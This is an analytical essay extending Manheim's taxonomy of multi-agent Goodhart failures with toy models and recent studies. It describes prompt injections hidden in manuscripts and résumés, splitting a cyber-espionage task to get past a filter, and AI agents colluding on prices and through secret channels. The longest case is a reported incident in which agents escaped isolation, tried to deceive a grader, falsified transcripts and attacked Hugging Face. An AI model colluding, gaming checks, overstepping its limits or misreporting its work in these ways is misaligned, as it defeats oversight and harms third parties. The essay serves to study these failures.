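*CONSCIENTIA* (Sinha, Das and colleagues, 2026) reports a less clear result from a simulation in which the liars adapt. The simulation places 150 "Blue" and 100 "Red" agents in a simplified New York City. Blue agents try to reach assigned destinations, while Red agents earn money by persuading them to pass billboards. No agent can see another's colour. All the agents began as copies of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and Sinha and colleagues repeatedly retrained both sides on the results of earlier runs.

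The share of Blue agents that reached their destination rose from 46.0% at the start to 57.3% in run 10. Between 70.7% and 82.0% passed a billboard, depending on the run. The agents were safest in run 8, when 70.7% passed a billboard, but only 44.7% reached their destination in that run.

Blue agents rejected more than 90% of the Red agents' suggestions to go to a billboard, but this alone doesn't show good judgement, because they also rejected most of the honest advice they got from one another. At the start they followed about 7% of the bad suggestions and 12% of the good ones. By run 8 they followed 6% and 17%, so they had become somewhat better at telling the two apart, though they still rejected most suggestions of both kinds.

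Sinha and colleagues then reviewed 1,500 Blue journeys to see what made the steering work. Of the agents that met a Red agent once, 56.6% passed a billboard, compared with 94.8% of those that had several such meetings. Of the agents that rejected the first malicious suggestion, 84.6% eventually passed a billboard. They take this as evidence that persistent persuasion wears agents down.

However, 49.5% of the Blue agents that never met a Red agent also passed a billboard. The Blue agents' prompts, which the paper reproduces, give a start and a destination and do not mention billboards, so an agent could easily pass one by chance. A single meeting raises that figure by only about seven percentage points. The much higher figure for several meetings may partly reflect longer journeys, since an agent that wanders for longer will meet more Red agents and pass more billboards even if no Red agent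 influences it.

Sinha and colleagues also sorted conversations by matching keywords. One of their categories, "delayed compromise", has a success rate of 100% because it contains only agents that gave in. They call their analysis "diagnostic rather than fully causal". Measuring the effect of persuasion would require sending the same agents on the same journeys with and without Red agents.

### Hiding true reviews

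In Model 4.3, "input filtering", the opponent hides true evidence without adding anything false, so the remaining evidence is unrepresentative. Manheim notes that this can have effects similar to those of false data in systems where nobody can insert arbitrary false data.

Suppose ten customers have reviewed a restaurant honestly. Six gave it five stars and four gave it one.

| What the owner does | Five-star reviews | One-star reviews | Average |
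| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 6 | 4 | 3.4 |
| Hides two of the one-star reviews | 6 | 2 | 4.0 |
| Adds six false five-star reviews | 12 | 4 | 4.0 |

Hiding two one-star reviews raises the average as much as inventing six five-star reviews. Both tricks leave three five-star reviews for every one-star review, so a program that learns from the proportions cannot distinguish them. The gap grows as the owner hides more reviews. Hiding a third one-star review raises the average to about 4.43, which would otherwise take 18 false reviews. Hiding all four raises it to 5.0, which no number of false five-star reviews can achieve while a one-star review is visible.

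Filtering, unlike spoofing, cannot raise the average above the best true review, so a restaurant that nobody liked can get good reviews only by inventing them.

Hiding evidence is also harder to detect than faking it. A site can check whether each reviewer ate at the restaurant, but every review in the second row of the table would pass. To notice the problem, the site has to know about the reviews it didn't get, for example by sampling customers itself. The owner can also hide evidence without deleting reviews. Manheim mentions discouraging reviews from the customers who are likely to be least satisfied, which an owner could do by asking only customers who seem happy for a review.

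His financial example is traders who keep transactions out of public view by arranging them privately or in "dark pools", trading venues that do not display orders beforehand. A large seller may do this only to avoid driving down the price before it has finished selling. Whatever the seller's motive, a program that learns from public data will form a distorted estimate of supply.

### Facts that nobody mentions

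A group can also overlook evidence that no one is hiding. Suppose four agents have to choose between two job candidates, Anna and Ben. All four know the same three points in Ben's favour, and each knows a different point in Anna's favour. Together they have four points for Anna and three for Ben, so if the points carry equal weight, they should hire Anna. But if they discuss only what they all know, they will hire Ben.

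Psychologists call this a hidden profile, and human groups often fail at it. Anthropic gave groups of four agents hidden-profile tasks about hiring, investment and buying property, with 400 episodes per model. The agents discussed the choice and then voted. Groups of Mythos 5 agents gave the better option a majority in about 85% of episodes. Groups of the other models did so in between 17% and 36%, which is worse than tossing a coin. The tasks were not hard, since a single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time.

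The effect is the same as in Model 4.3, because the facts that drop out are mostly the ones that point to the right answer. But there is no opponent here, and all four agents would have preferred the better choice. When an agent never mentions what it knows, the evidence is filtered without intent. An agent may also mention its fact but not press it, or the others may discount it because it contradicts what everyone else seems to think. In those cases, the group had the evidence but gave it too little weight. The percentages don't show which of these happened.

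Anthropic points out that trusting everyone less would help a model against the lying scout but hurt it in the group test, where it has to believe one colleague against an apparent consensus. Mythos 5 did well on both tests, so its advantage cannot just be greater suspicion. Anthropic suggests that agents lack an equivalent of institutions such as courts, which discount the testimony of interested parties but protect a lone witness.

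### Changing the reward, the labels or the output

Goal co-option leaves the outside world alone. Manheim describes three forms:

- **Model 5.1, external reward function modification.** The opponent changes what the victim tries to achieve.
- **Model 5.2, output interception.** The opponent changes the victim's decision after the victim has made it.
- **Model 5.3, data or label interception.** The opponent changes the stored scoring rules or data that the victim learns from.

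Say a bank's lending program gets a reward of 1 for every loan that a customer repays and a penalty of 10 for every default. In one group of borrowers, 10 out of 100 past loans ended in default. The expected reward from another loan to this group is slightly negative, so the program doesn't make one. Someone with access to the bank's computers wants the program to lend to this group anyway.

| What the opponent changes | Expected reward per loan, as the program calculates it | Result |
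| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.90 × 1 − 0.10 × 10 = −0.10 | The program refuses |
| The penalty, from 10 to 8 (5.1) | 0.90 × 1 − 0.10 × 8 = +0.10 | The program approves |
| The program's answer, on its way to the payment system (5.2) | −0.10 | The program refuses, but the bank pays |
| One label, from "default" to "repaid" (5.3) | 0.91 × 1 − 0.09 × 10 = +0.01 | The program approves |

A single label is enough here because the group was already close to the break-even point. Larger effects may still require changing only a small part of the data. Manheim cites an attack by Xiao, Xiao and Eckert on support vector machines, a standard type of classifier, in which changing a limited number of training labels severely damaged performance.

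The bank would have to look for each change in a different place. Testing the program would not reveal the intercepted answer, because the program itself still refuses the loan. Comparing the training data with the repayment records would reveal the false label. The lower penalty is visible in the code, but Manheim warns that slight changes to a reward function may have no obvious effect until after deployment.

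Model 5.3 includes changes to the data a victim receives, so it is similar to spoofing. In spoofing, a sham order reaches the victim through a channel open to every trader, whereas in Model 5.3 an interceptor alters data in the victim's own storage or on its way there. Manheim thinks insecure computers are a tempting target because breaking in may take much less effort than fooling the model. An intruder who changes nothing can still watch how the victim makes decisions and use that knowledge for other attacks.

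In goal co-option, someone other than the rewarded model tampers with the score for their own purposes. When a rewarded model rewrites its own tests, the tampering is a cobra effect, because the designer's reward prompts it.

### Hidden text for AI reviewers

In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported that researchers had hidden instructions to AI systems in their manuscripts, in case a reviewer asked a language model to assess them. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, found 18 such manuscripts on the preprint server arXiv. Ten demanded a positive review, three told the model to recommend acceptance, and two did both. The other three supplied an outline of the review, with major strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention. Lin regards 18 as a lower bound, since authors could remove the text before making a manuscript public.

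One author planned to withdraw the manuscript. Another defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who break the rules by using AI. Lin rejects this defence because a request for something neutral or absurd would expose the reviewer without helping the author, so a trap does not need to ask for praise.

Organisers of machine-learning conferences have since set traps of roughly this kind. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) requires authors to review each other's papers and bans the use of AI for this. According to Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use*, ICML sent out papers with hidden instructions to include certain telltale phrases, caught about 2% of authors, and rejected their papers. NeurIPS did something similar in 2026, but its trap gave one reviewer false evidence about a paper's authors. The Scientist's *A Trap for AI Use in Peer Reviews Sparks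 Controversy* describes how the computer scientist Sören Auer noticed the hidden text in a paper he was reviewing, assumed that its authors had put it there, and at first rejected the paper.

How well the authors' instructions work is less clear. Lin cites an experiment by Ye and colleagues in which hidden text raised average review scores from 5.34 to 7.99. In Lin's own tests, hidden text made no difference when the user explicitly asked for a critical review. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports that some AI reviewers remain highly vulnerable, while others are considerably more resistant. Authors can suffer consequences in any case. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reports that a publisher has retracted a biomechanics paper that contained such a hidden prompt.

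These instructions are hard to place in Manheim's scheme. Someone who submits a manuscript can only supply a document and has no access to the reviewer's computer, which suggests input spoofing. But the instructions are to praise the paper instead of assessing it, and if the model follows them, the effect is much like Model 5.1, where the opponent replaces the victim's goal. The two categories are easy to separate in a system that stores its goal separately from its data. A language model receives both as text, so an opponent who controls only the data can sometimes change the goal.

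Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, examined 196,682 real résumés from the recruitment company hireEZ and found hidden text meant to influence screening software in about 1% of them. More than 90% of these insertions listed skills or work experience, some of it invented, and contained no instructions. An invented job is input spoofing, because the screening program keeps its goal and receives a false fact. A hidden list of skills the applicant really has is true, but the applicant shows it to the program and conceals it from human readers.

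Zhang and colleagues measured how common the practice is but not whether it got anyone a job. *ResumeShield* (2026) summarises experiments in which inserted self-promotion improved an applicant's ranking when applicants were of similar quality and few of them did it. The advantage collapsed once the practice became widespread. The employer is then left with less reliable résumés.

Authors can also influence an AI reviewer without hiding or inventing anything. Gal (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, reports that rewording an abstract without changing the science raised ratings from Gemini 3 Flash by 1.31 points on a ten-point scale and those from GPT 5.4 Mini by 0.88. This is adversarial misalignment because the author exploits the reviewer's bias toward certain wording while leaving the evidence true. A search for hidden text will not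 detect the rewording, and Gal notes that it is hard to distinguish from ordinary editing.

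## Coordinated subversion by groups of agents

Manheim's list leaves out coordinated subversion, in which several agents act together, by agreement or by parallel behaviour, to defeat a metric or a check. Most of the opponents in his examples act alone, as does an author who rewords an abstract to please an AI reviewer.

### Checks that compare agents

When a regulator compares agents with one another, two liars can do far more than twice the damage of one. Suppose a bank asks three agents to rate a loan's risk from 0 to 10 and uses the median, or middle, rating. The honest rating is 5.

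| Ratings | Median | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 5, 5, 10 | 5 | 6.7 |
| 5, 10, 10 | 10 | 8.3 |

One liar does not change the median here, but two liars can get the result they want. The honest rating is then the outlier, so a bank that penalises outliers would penalise the only agent that told the truth. More generally, with 2m + 1 ratings, m liars cannot push the median outside the range of the honest ratings, but m + 1 liars can set it to any value.

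The median protects the bank only if the agents file false ratings independently. If each agent independently has a 10% chance of filing a false 10, the median of three ratings is wrong 2.8% of the time and the median of five is wrong 0.9% of the time. If the agents always file false ratings together, the median is wrong 10% of the time, however many agents the bank asks.

A group can also get past a check that examines its members one at a time. Suppose a filter blocks any request with a danger score of 10 or more. A task that scores 12 gets through if it is split into four requests that score 3 each. Anderson describes a real case in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an August 2026 post for the Cooperative AI Foundation. A hacking group known as GTG-1002 had Anthropic's Claude break a cyber-espionage campaign into harmless-looking subtasks. Other copies of Claude then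 carried out the subtasks, which they could do without knowing the campaign's purpose.

### How agents come to act together

Two of the bank's agents can end up filing the same false 10 in at least three ways. They may agree on it in messages. They may adjust to each other in public without agreeing on anything. If the bank publishes past ratings, one agent can try a 6, see that nobody objects, and find next time that another agent has also moved to 6. Or the two agents may be copies of one model that respond to the same prompt in the same way, without either knowing that the other exists.

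The bank can stop an agreement by cutting off private messages, but agents that adjust to public ratings will keep coordinating until the bank stops publishing the ratings. Neither measure affects copies that produce the same decisions because they run the same model. To prevent that, the bank would have to use different models, or at least give the copies different information.

### Paying agents to report

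Economists have a standard remedy for explicit agreements. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986), Jean Tirole analysed a firm in which a worker can bribe the supervisor to hide what the supervisor has found. In his model, the supervisor can conceal evidence but not forge it.

Suppose a firm pays a contractor £100 for a difficult job and £60 for an easy one, and an inspector sometimes finds proof that a job was easy. The contractor gains £40 if the inspector hides the proof, so it will pay the inspector up to £40 to do so. The firm can outbid the contractor by paying the inspector £40 for each proof. But a job proved easy then costs the firm £60 + £40 = £100, which is what it would have paid with no inspector.

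The firm does better if bribery is inefficient. If the risk of getting caught makes a £40 bribe worth only £20 to the inspector, a reward slightly above £20 is enough, and the firm keeps almost £20. The firm can also recover the reward by lowering the inspector's salary. If one job in four yields a proof, the £40 rewards average £10 a job, and an inspector who does not mind the uncertainty will accept £10 a job less in fixed pay.

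Buying silence costs more when there are several witnesses. Suppose three workers hold the same proof and the firm pays £15 to whoever reports first. Each worker wants at least £15 to keep quiet, so the contractor would have to spend £45 to protect a gain of £40, while the firm pays only £15. Competition authorities rely on similar reasoning when they offer leniency to the first cartel member to confess.

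The remedy fails if agents can forge the evidence, because the firm then pays £40 for every forgery and creates its own cobra effect. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey by Idowu and colleagues that considers adapting leniency and whistleblowing to AI agents. The survey lists several open problems, including working out which agent was responsible, dealing with agents whose identity is fluid, and telling harmful collusion from useful cooperation. The remedy also assumes that each agent wants something for itself. Agents that share a goal don't have to bribe each other, and a reward for informing may not tempt any of them.

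### Price floors by the third round

Buyers in a market also compare offers, and the lowest one is a good proxy for a fair price as long as sellers try to undercut each other. Anthropic tested whether AI sellers would do so in a Bertrand game, the textbook model in which sellers of the same product set prices and buyers choose the cheapest. Three to eight agents took part, all with the same wholesale cost and each trying to maximise its own profit.

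Sellers who compete repeatedly can have an incentive to collude. Suppose the wholesale cost is 10, there are 100 buyers a round, and four sellers all charge 15. Each sells 25 units and earns 125 a round. A seller that cuts its price to 14.99 gets all the buyers and earns 499 that round, but almost nothing afterwards if the others respond with a price war. It would have earned 500 over four rounds at the high price. A seller that expects the game to last more than four rounds should therefore hold its price, provided it trusts the others to hold theirs.

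When Anthropic gave the agents a private channel, they began to collude in the first round, when one of them wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would serve which niche. By the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Anthropic then removed all direct channels, and the agents matched each other's prices to the penny through a public board of listings.

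The result with the private channel clearly shows that this can happen, though Anthropic does not say how many games it ran. The result with the public board is harder to interpret. Sellers in a competitive market also end up with equal prices, at about 10 in this example, so we would need to know how far above cost the agents' matching prices were, and Anthropic doesn't report that. Copies of one model with identical costs might also choose the same price without looking at the board. Running the game with the board hidden would help show whether the agents used it to match prices or arrived at the same price independently.

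### Copies that choose alike

Anthropic's other experiments show how strong this tendency can be. In an early version of the game-building project, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of the code the same name. In several runs of a writing workshop where the agents could choose any subject, several of them called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a group to build something impressive, over half of the agents chose either a ray tracer (a program that renders images by simulating light) or a compiler that can compile itself, although they could have told each other their plans.

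Making the same choice doesn't always help the agents. Anthropic also had them play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting but all do better if all cooperate. Although they could talk to each other, they all settled on the same strategy and defected together, which ruined their rewards. The price game has much the same structure, but they cooperated in it. So a regulator can't assume that copies will collude, but it also can't treat three matching reports from copies as three independent pieces of evidence.

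Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and will not all be Claude models. It still expects them to behave more alike than people would in the same situation.

### Collusion as a loss to the shared goal

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) looks for collusion among agents that are supposed to cooperate, unlike the rival sellers in the price game. The agents schedule meetings, allocate software tasks or transfer hospital patients. They discuss the problem for several rounds, then each chooses an action, and a known formula gives the reward for the whole group.

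Because the formula is known, the cost of collusion is measurable. Let F(x) be the shared reward when the agents make the joint choice x, and let x* be the choice they make in normal operation. A coalition S is "Δ-collusive" if

F(x*) − F(x_S, x_rest) ≥ Δ,

where x_S is what the coalition chooses and x_rest is what the others choose. The left-hand side is the regret, meaning the reward that the group has lost. By this definition a pair of honest but clumsy agents would also be collusive, so the experiments compare each model with itself in a control condition.

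A second measure, coalition advantage, shows who bears the loss. It is the average regret of agents outside the coalition minus the average regret of its members. An agent's regret is the extra reward it could have had by changing its own choice while all the others kept theirs.

Suppose three agents are dividing up jobs, and the best plan earns each of them 4. A and B take the best jobs, earn 5 each and leave C a job worth 1. The total falls from 12 to 11, so the shared regret is 1. But C took the best job left, so it has no regret of its own. If A and B also could not have done better, the coalition advantage is zero. Now suppose A and B also tell C that the last job is taken. C earns nothing although a job worth 1 was available, and the coalition advantage rises to 1. The measure is therefore better at detecting a coalition that misleads outsiders than one that only takes the best jobs.

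In the main experiment, Nakamura and colleagues gave two agents a secret channel without suggesting any improper use for it. Coalition advantage rose in 11 of 19 models. Nakamura and colleagues call this "unprompted collusion", which is a strong term for the evidence. If the channel had no effect and rises and falls were equally likely, 11 or more of the 19 models would show a rise about a third of the time. Nakamura and colleagues test the size of the increases separately. When they told the two agents to maximise their own joint reward, the advantage rose in 15 of 19 models. By chance, 15 or more would show a rise only about 1% of the time.

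In one of the unprompted messages that Nakamura and colleagues print, an agent claims a task that suits it and proposes that the two agents avoid duplicating work, as a good colleague would. The pair may do better simply because it has an extra channel, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of more communication.

Their comparison of the agents' messages with their actions is more useful. An AI judge that read the messages found a marked increase in collusion in only 2 of the 19 unprompted models. In other cases agents planned to collude but often chose innocent actions, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". A monitor that reads only messages would raise false alarms about these agents and could miss a coalition whose members write little.

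In the hospital task, coalitions trying to lower the shared reward succeeded more reliably if they included the agent that controlled supplies. In the meeting task, several agents repeated the same false claim, for example that a colleague was away all week. Belief in the claim grew roughly in proportion to the number of liars, without the sudden jump that a median produces. The shared reward fell less than one would expect given the increase in belief. Auditing the secret channel and checking claims against the facts both significantly reduced collusion.

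Nakamura and colleagues assume that the auditor already knows which agents form the coalition. A regulator usually has to find that out.

### A written ban and enforced fines

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues test a remedy that relies only on public evidence. They use Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and the total output determines the price. Two AI firms make the same two products and can see the market's history, but they cannot communicate directly. Firms in this position can still collude by each specializing in a different product.

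The experiment had 90 runs under each of three regimes. The first had no rules. In the second, each firm's prompt contained a written ban on collusion. In the third, a program monitored public signs of collusion and applied a published scale of penalties: a warning, then fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profit, then temporary exclusion. Firms could also earn back their good standing.

| Regime | Average collusion tier (0 to 4) | Runs in the severe tier |
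| --- | --- | --- |
| No rules | 3.10 | 50.0% |
| Written ban | 3.02 | 44.4% |
| Published rules with fines | 1.82 | 5.6% |

The ban made little difference, and for pairs of GPT-5 Mini firms the average tier was higher with it than without. The fines reduced the tier in all six combinations of models. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain this by deterrence. If p is the probability that a penalty follows, S the size of the penalty and Δπ the extra profit from colluding, then

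p · S ≥ Δπ

is enough to make collusion unprofitable, whether or not the firms care about the rules.

However, the tier measures how the firms divide the market, not what buyers pay. It depends on how much each firm specialises and how concentrated the market for each product is, compared with a competitive benchmark. The enforcement program also monitors specialisation and concentration, so the study evaluates the penalties largely by the same quantities that trigger them.

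The difference from prices can be large. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, who set out to replicate a 2024 experiment by Lin, Ojha and colleagues, report that each firm in it could make one product at a cost of 40 a unit and the other at 50, and that the price was 100 minus half the total output. The firms often ended up making about 80 units of their cheaper product and 5 of the other.

| What each firm makes (cheaper product, dearer product) | Price | Profit per firm and round |
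| --- | --- | --- |
| 46.7 and 26.7 (competitive benchmark) | 63.3 | 1,444 |
| 60 and 0 (full division at monopoly output) | 70.0 | 1,800 |
| 80 and 5 | 57.5 | 1,438 |

Full division harms buyers. The 80-and-5 pattern would also fall in the severe tier, because specialisation is more than three times the benchmark, yet buyers pay less than under competition and the firms gain nothing. The tier is itself a proxy and may not match the harm that the regulator wants to prevent. Total profit fell under the fines, from about 79,800 to 66,800 a run, but the fines themselves account for some of that drop. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues recognise that firms may learn to game fixed thresholds.

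Without rules, pairs of the same model averaged a tier of about 2.98 and mixed pairs about 3.22, so firms evidently do not need to run the same model to coordinate by adjusting to public signals. A bank that replaced two of its three identical agents with other models would protect itself against shared quirks, but perhaps not against this kind of coordination.

### The Hugging Face incident

The largest real case so far took place at OpenAI in July 2026. To test its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, the company launched tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep apart. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report for METR and Redwood Research that about 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for each other on an internal system and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About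 700 of these agents then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Many of the agents on the message board had tasks that errors in the benchmark made impossible to solve in the intended way. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the answers that counted as success. But they had read the paper describing the benchmark, which led them to believe that the scorer would also read the record of their actions and disqualify cheats. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers. Instead, hundreds of them spent days looking for ways to deceive the grader they expected.

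The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this search. Wijk and colleagues judge that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the scoring worked. They had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and finding solutions or records for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the classifications in detail. Anderson, writing on the day their report came out, says the agents wanted the answers to their tests. The two accounts differ mostly in emphasis, but the report is based on far more evidence.

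The group also did things that no member could have done alone. An agent stops running when it submits its work, so it never learns how the scorer treated that work. On the message board, agents near the end of their budget agreed to try risky experiments and let the others see the results, although this could ruin their own chance of passing. Other agents recruited them for this and sometimes pressured them heavily. One agent gave out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active.

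This casts doubt on the idea of rewarding agents for informing on the group. Most agents shared what they found with no clear benefit to their own task, and Wijk and colleagues saw little sign of free-riding. An agent that was willing to give up its score for the group might not have reported the group in exchange for a higher score. However, many of the agents that risked their scores this way believed they had already spoilt their own chances, so they may have had little to lose.

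The evidence has gaps. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. The investigators spent six days at the company and had AI systems, which they describe as often unreliable, read much of some 1,300 very long transcripts. The agents had falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts. All the falsifications the investigators noticed were small tests, but they cannot rule out having missed better ones.

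OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the models' actions were misaligned with the goals of their tasks and that the models were operating under reduced safeguards. Anderson notes that OpenAI had deliberately switched off its monitoring for these tests. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the safeguards it uses in its products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. If so, the incident is better evidence of what a group of agents may do when unmonitored than of whether the group could get past a working monitor.

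### Collusion, imitation or shared training

Anderson's main conclusion is that a group of agents can lack safety properties that each of its members has. He thinks the group made individual agents' misbehaviour worse, because agents treated their peers' participation in the attack as a reason to continue it. He cautions that an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat, so those that found it may have been easy to persuade. He also notes that it was unclear how much alignment training the models had received, and calls his claims about the incident somewhat speculative.

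When one agent confirmed that a way into Hugging Face's systems worked, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours. The speed of this rise could reflect imitation, but the message also gave every agent the same new opportunity, so agents that paid no attention to what their peers were doing might also have joined at about the same time.

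The evidence of an agreement is better. Agents accepted assignments, kept commitments to their own disadvantage, and developed rules for when to wait and who could veto a plan. They often stated in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and a few hesitated on ethical grounds. One refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. "Collusion" seems a fair word for this, even though it began with a single agent asking for help.

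Shared training may explain why the agents coordinated so easily. Greenblatt's summary (2026), published under the same title as the full report, attributes most of the activity to one internal OpenAI model and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents often understood very terse messages at once, and Wijk and colleagues suggest this may be because they were the same or similar models working on similar tasks. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training models to work as subagents, which take orders from a coordinating agent, was an important reason they deferred to each other. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's account, the behaviour emerged more than two months before the incident. The METR and Redwood investigation did not cover how it arose in training.

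An experiment could separate these causes better than the transcripts can. Researchers could give agents with solvable tasks the technical information from the board, and show only half of them that others had joined the attack. If many more agents in that half took part than in the other, imitation would be a separate cause. Repeating the test with models from another developer would show whether OpenAI's training was responsible.

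The problem may not be confined to OpenAI. Anderson reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 using public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other test runs. He considers that case less serious, and suspects that Anthropic also trains its models as subagents. If it does, similar training could explain both cases.

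## Whether the subtypes are distinct and complete

The agents that attacked Hugging Face wanted to deceive a grader, which would be input spoofing. They also broke into another company's systems, which is close to goal co-option, and they acted by agreement, which Manheim's list does not cover. A single case can combine several subtypes without discrediting the classification, but each part of the case should fit exactly one subtype.

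### The reduction to single-agent failures

Manheim's own view seems to make a separate list of multi-agent failures unnecessary. In his reply to *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, he said a key point of his 2019 paper was that all multi-agent failures are really single-agent failures caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. Under the paper's definition, failure occurs only when an agent's objective stops matching its goal, as in regressional and extremal Goodhart, or when the learned relationship between actions, metric and goal changes, as in causal Goodhart.

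Many of the toy models do reduce in this way. The victim of goal poisoning picks a noisy option and gets less than its score, which is regressional Goodhart. Agents that together push a metric past its limit produce extremal Goodhart. Even the case where an intruder turns a bank program's refusal into an approval can count as causal Goodhart, because the program relies on the false assumption that its answer determines what the bank does.

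The subtypes also specify where the error comes from, which affects how it behaves. Suppose a hospital rates a supplier by the average of 100 readings, each equal to the true quality plus an error. If the errors are random and independent with a standard deviation of 10, the error in the average has a standard deviation of only 1. If the supplier instead adds 10 points to every reading, the average is 10 points too high, however many readings the hospital takes. Both cases fit the description "metric equals goal plus error", so that description alone does not distinguish them.

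The reduction fails for fishing groups that foresee the damage. In the earlier example of three groups that share a stock, each pursues its own goal directly and predicts the result correctly, so no metric has diverged from a goal. A single owner of all three fleets would leave the extra tonne in the sea, because catching it brings in 1 but reduces later catches by 1.5. The loss arises only because three parties decide separately. Manheim partly concedes this in a comment. He finds nothing special about metrics or models in the multi-agent setting, but says that coordination problems, contention for resources and game-theoretic dynamics can make things much worse.

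Research on groups of AI systems raises a different doubt. Anderson argues that a group need not share its members' safety properties. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog reports tests in which "AI organizations", teams of agents with a common goal, find solutions that are more effective but less ethical. It warns that agents trained individually for alignment can still act in misaligned ways together. This work does not refute Manheim. A filter makes an ordinary single-agent error when it passes four harmless-looking requests that add up to an attack, because the danger of one request is a poor proxy for the danger of the whole task. But the reduction does not imply that a group is safe if each member passes its tests alone.

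### Simplified models of other agents

Manheim also argues that multi-agent failures are unavoidable. He relies partly on Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019), which is about agents that are part of the world they reason about. Such an agent is smaller than its world, so it cannot hold a complete model of it.

An agent among others has to predict what they will do, but it cannot do so exactly because a real system has far more possible states than any model can represent. Even in poker without betting, each additional player multiplies the number of possible situations by roughly a thousand. The others are also predicting the agent, so an exact model of them would have to include their model of it. Manheim applies a theorem by Conant and Ashby in reverse to conclude that control will be imperfect if a system is more complex than the controller's model of it. Optimisation makes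 this worse by moving the system away from the states in which the agent learned its model.

The imperfection may be small, though. A thermostat can keep a room within about a degree of the right temperature without any model of the weather or of the people who open the windows. The theorem does not give the size of the error, so it cannot support Manheim's further claim that the problems will "inevitably worsen" as systems become more complex. Whether they worsen depends on whether agents' models of one another improve more slowly than their behaviour becomes more complicated, which is an empirical question.

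Some agents do not need a model of their opponent. A player who chooses rock, paper or scissors at random breaks even on average against any opponent. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that in two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum payoff whatever the opponent does. Two-player limit hold'em is such a game, and Manheim himself cites work that has "essentially weakly solved" it. His argument is stronger for games with more players or partly shared interests.

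It may be strongest where agents share a goal, because there can be several good solutions that don't fit together. Hammond and colleagues fine-tuned one GPT-3.5 model on American driving rules, which have drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, which have them pull over to the left. The two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with two for models without this training, even though blocking the vehicle served neither model's goal. The experimenters chose conventions that clash, so the failure rate is not an estimate for real roads, but it does show how much harm a wrong assumption about a partner with the same goal can do.

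### Old problems under new names

Manheim presented his paper in a post on embedded agents, where he addressed the objection that game theory already studies how agents interact. He replied that game theory assumes rational agents who know one another's goals. A theorist can instead assume that the agents are uncertain about these goals, but must then assign probabilities to a set of possible goals, which may not include an agent's real one.

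One skeptical commenter thought the assumptions seemed acceptable for simple settings, and that overfishing would happen even if everyone knew exactly what it would lead to. Of Manheim's five failures, only accidental steering looked new to the commenter. Coordination failure looked like a large-scale prisoner's dilemma, and adversarial misalignment like a special case of the principal-agent problem. Spoofing, filtering and goal co-option looked like special cases of adversarial misalignment, with links to computer security. Manheim agreed that much related work existed, in fields from public policy to evolutionary theory. He considered writing another paper to map the connections, but worried about the size of the job and was unsure how useful it would be.

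The commenter is right that most of the parts are familiar, but two of the matches are too loose. In a typical prisoner's dilemma, two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player 0. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. If both care only about the total, however, there is no dilemma, because cooperating raises the total from 5 to 6 if the other player cooperates and from 2 to 5 if the other defects. The sixteen Claude agents that overwrote one another's fixes to a compiler shared a goal, so they had no incentive to defect, and their problem was how to divide the work.

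Adversarial misalignment is also wider than the principal-agent problem. For example, a chess engine can steer its opponent into a weak opening without being the opponent's agent.

The commenter's last match, which puts spoofing, filtering and co-option under adversarial misalignment, is harder to dismiss. In Manheim's definition of the adversarial mode, the victim has an incomplete model of how an opponent can influence the system. A shopper who trusts false reviews fits this description. The modes are still distinct because the definition also requires the opponent to select cases that the victim handles badly, whereas someone who writes a false review invents one.

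### Where the boundaries give way

The joint paper separates adversarial misalignment from cobra effects by whether the regulator offers an incentive. But every selection rule rewards those it selects. Suppose a college admits anyone who scores above 80 on a test, and a place is worth £1,000 to an applicant. A charity pays £1,000 to anyone who scores above 80 on the same test. An applicant who would cheat for a gain of £600 or more will cheat in both cases. Under Manheim and Garrabrant's definitions, the college's case is adversarial misalignment and the charity's is a cobra effect, because only the charity sets out to change what the applicant wants.

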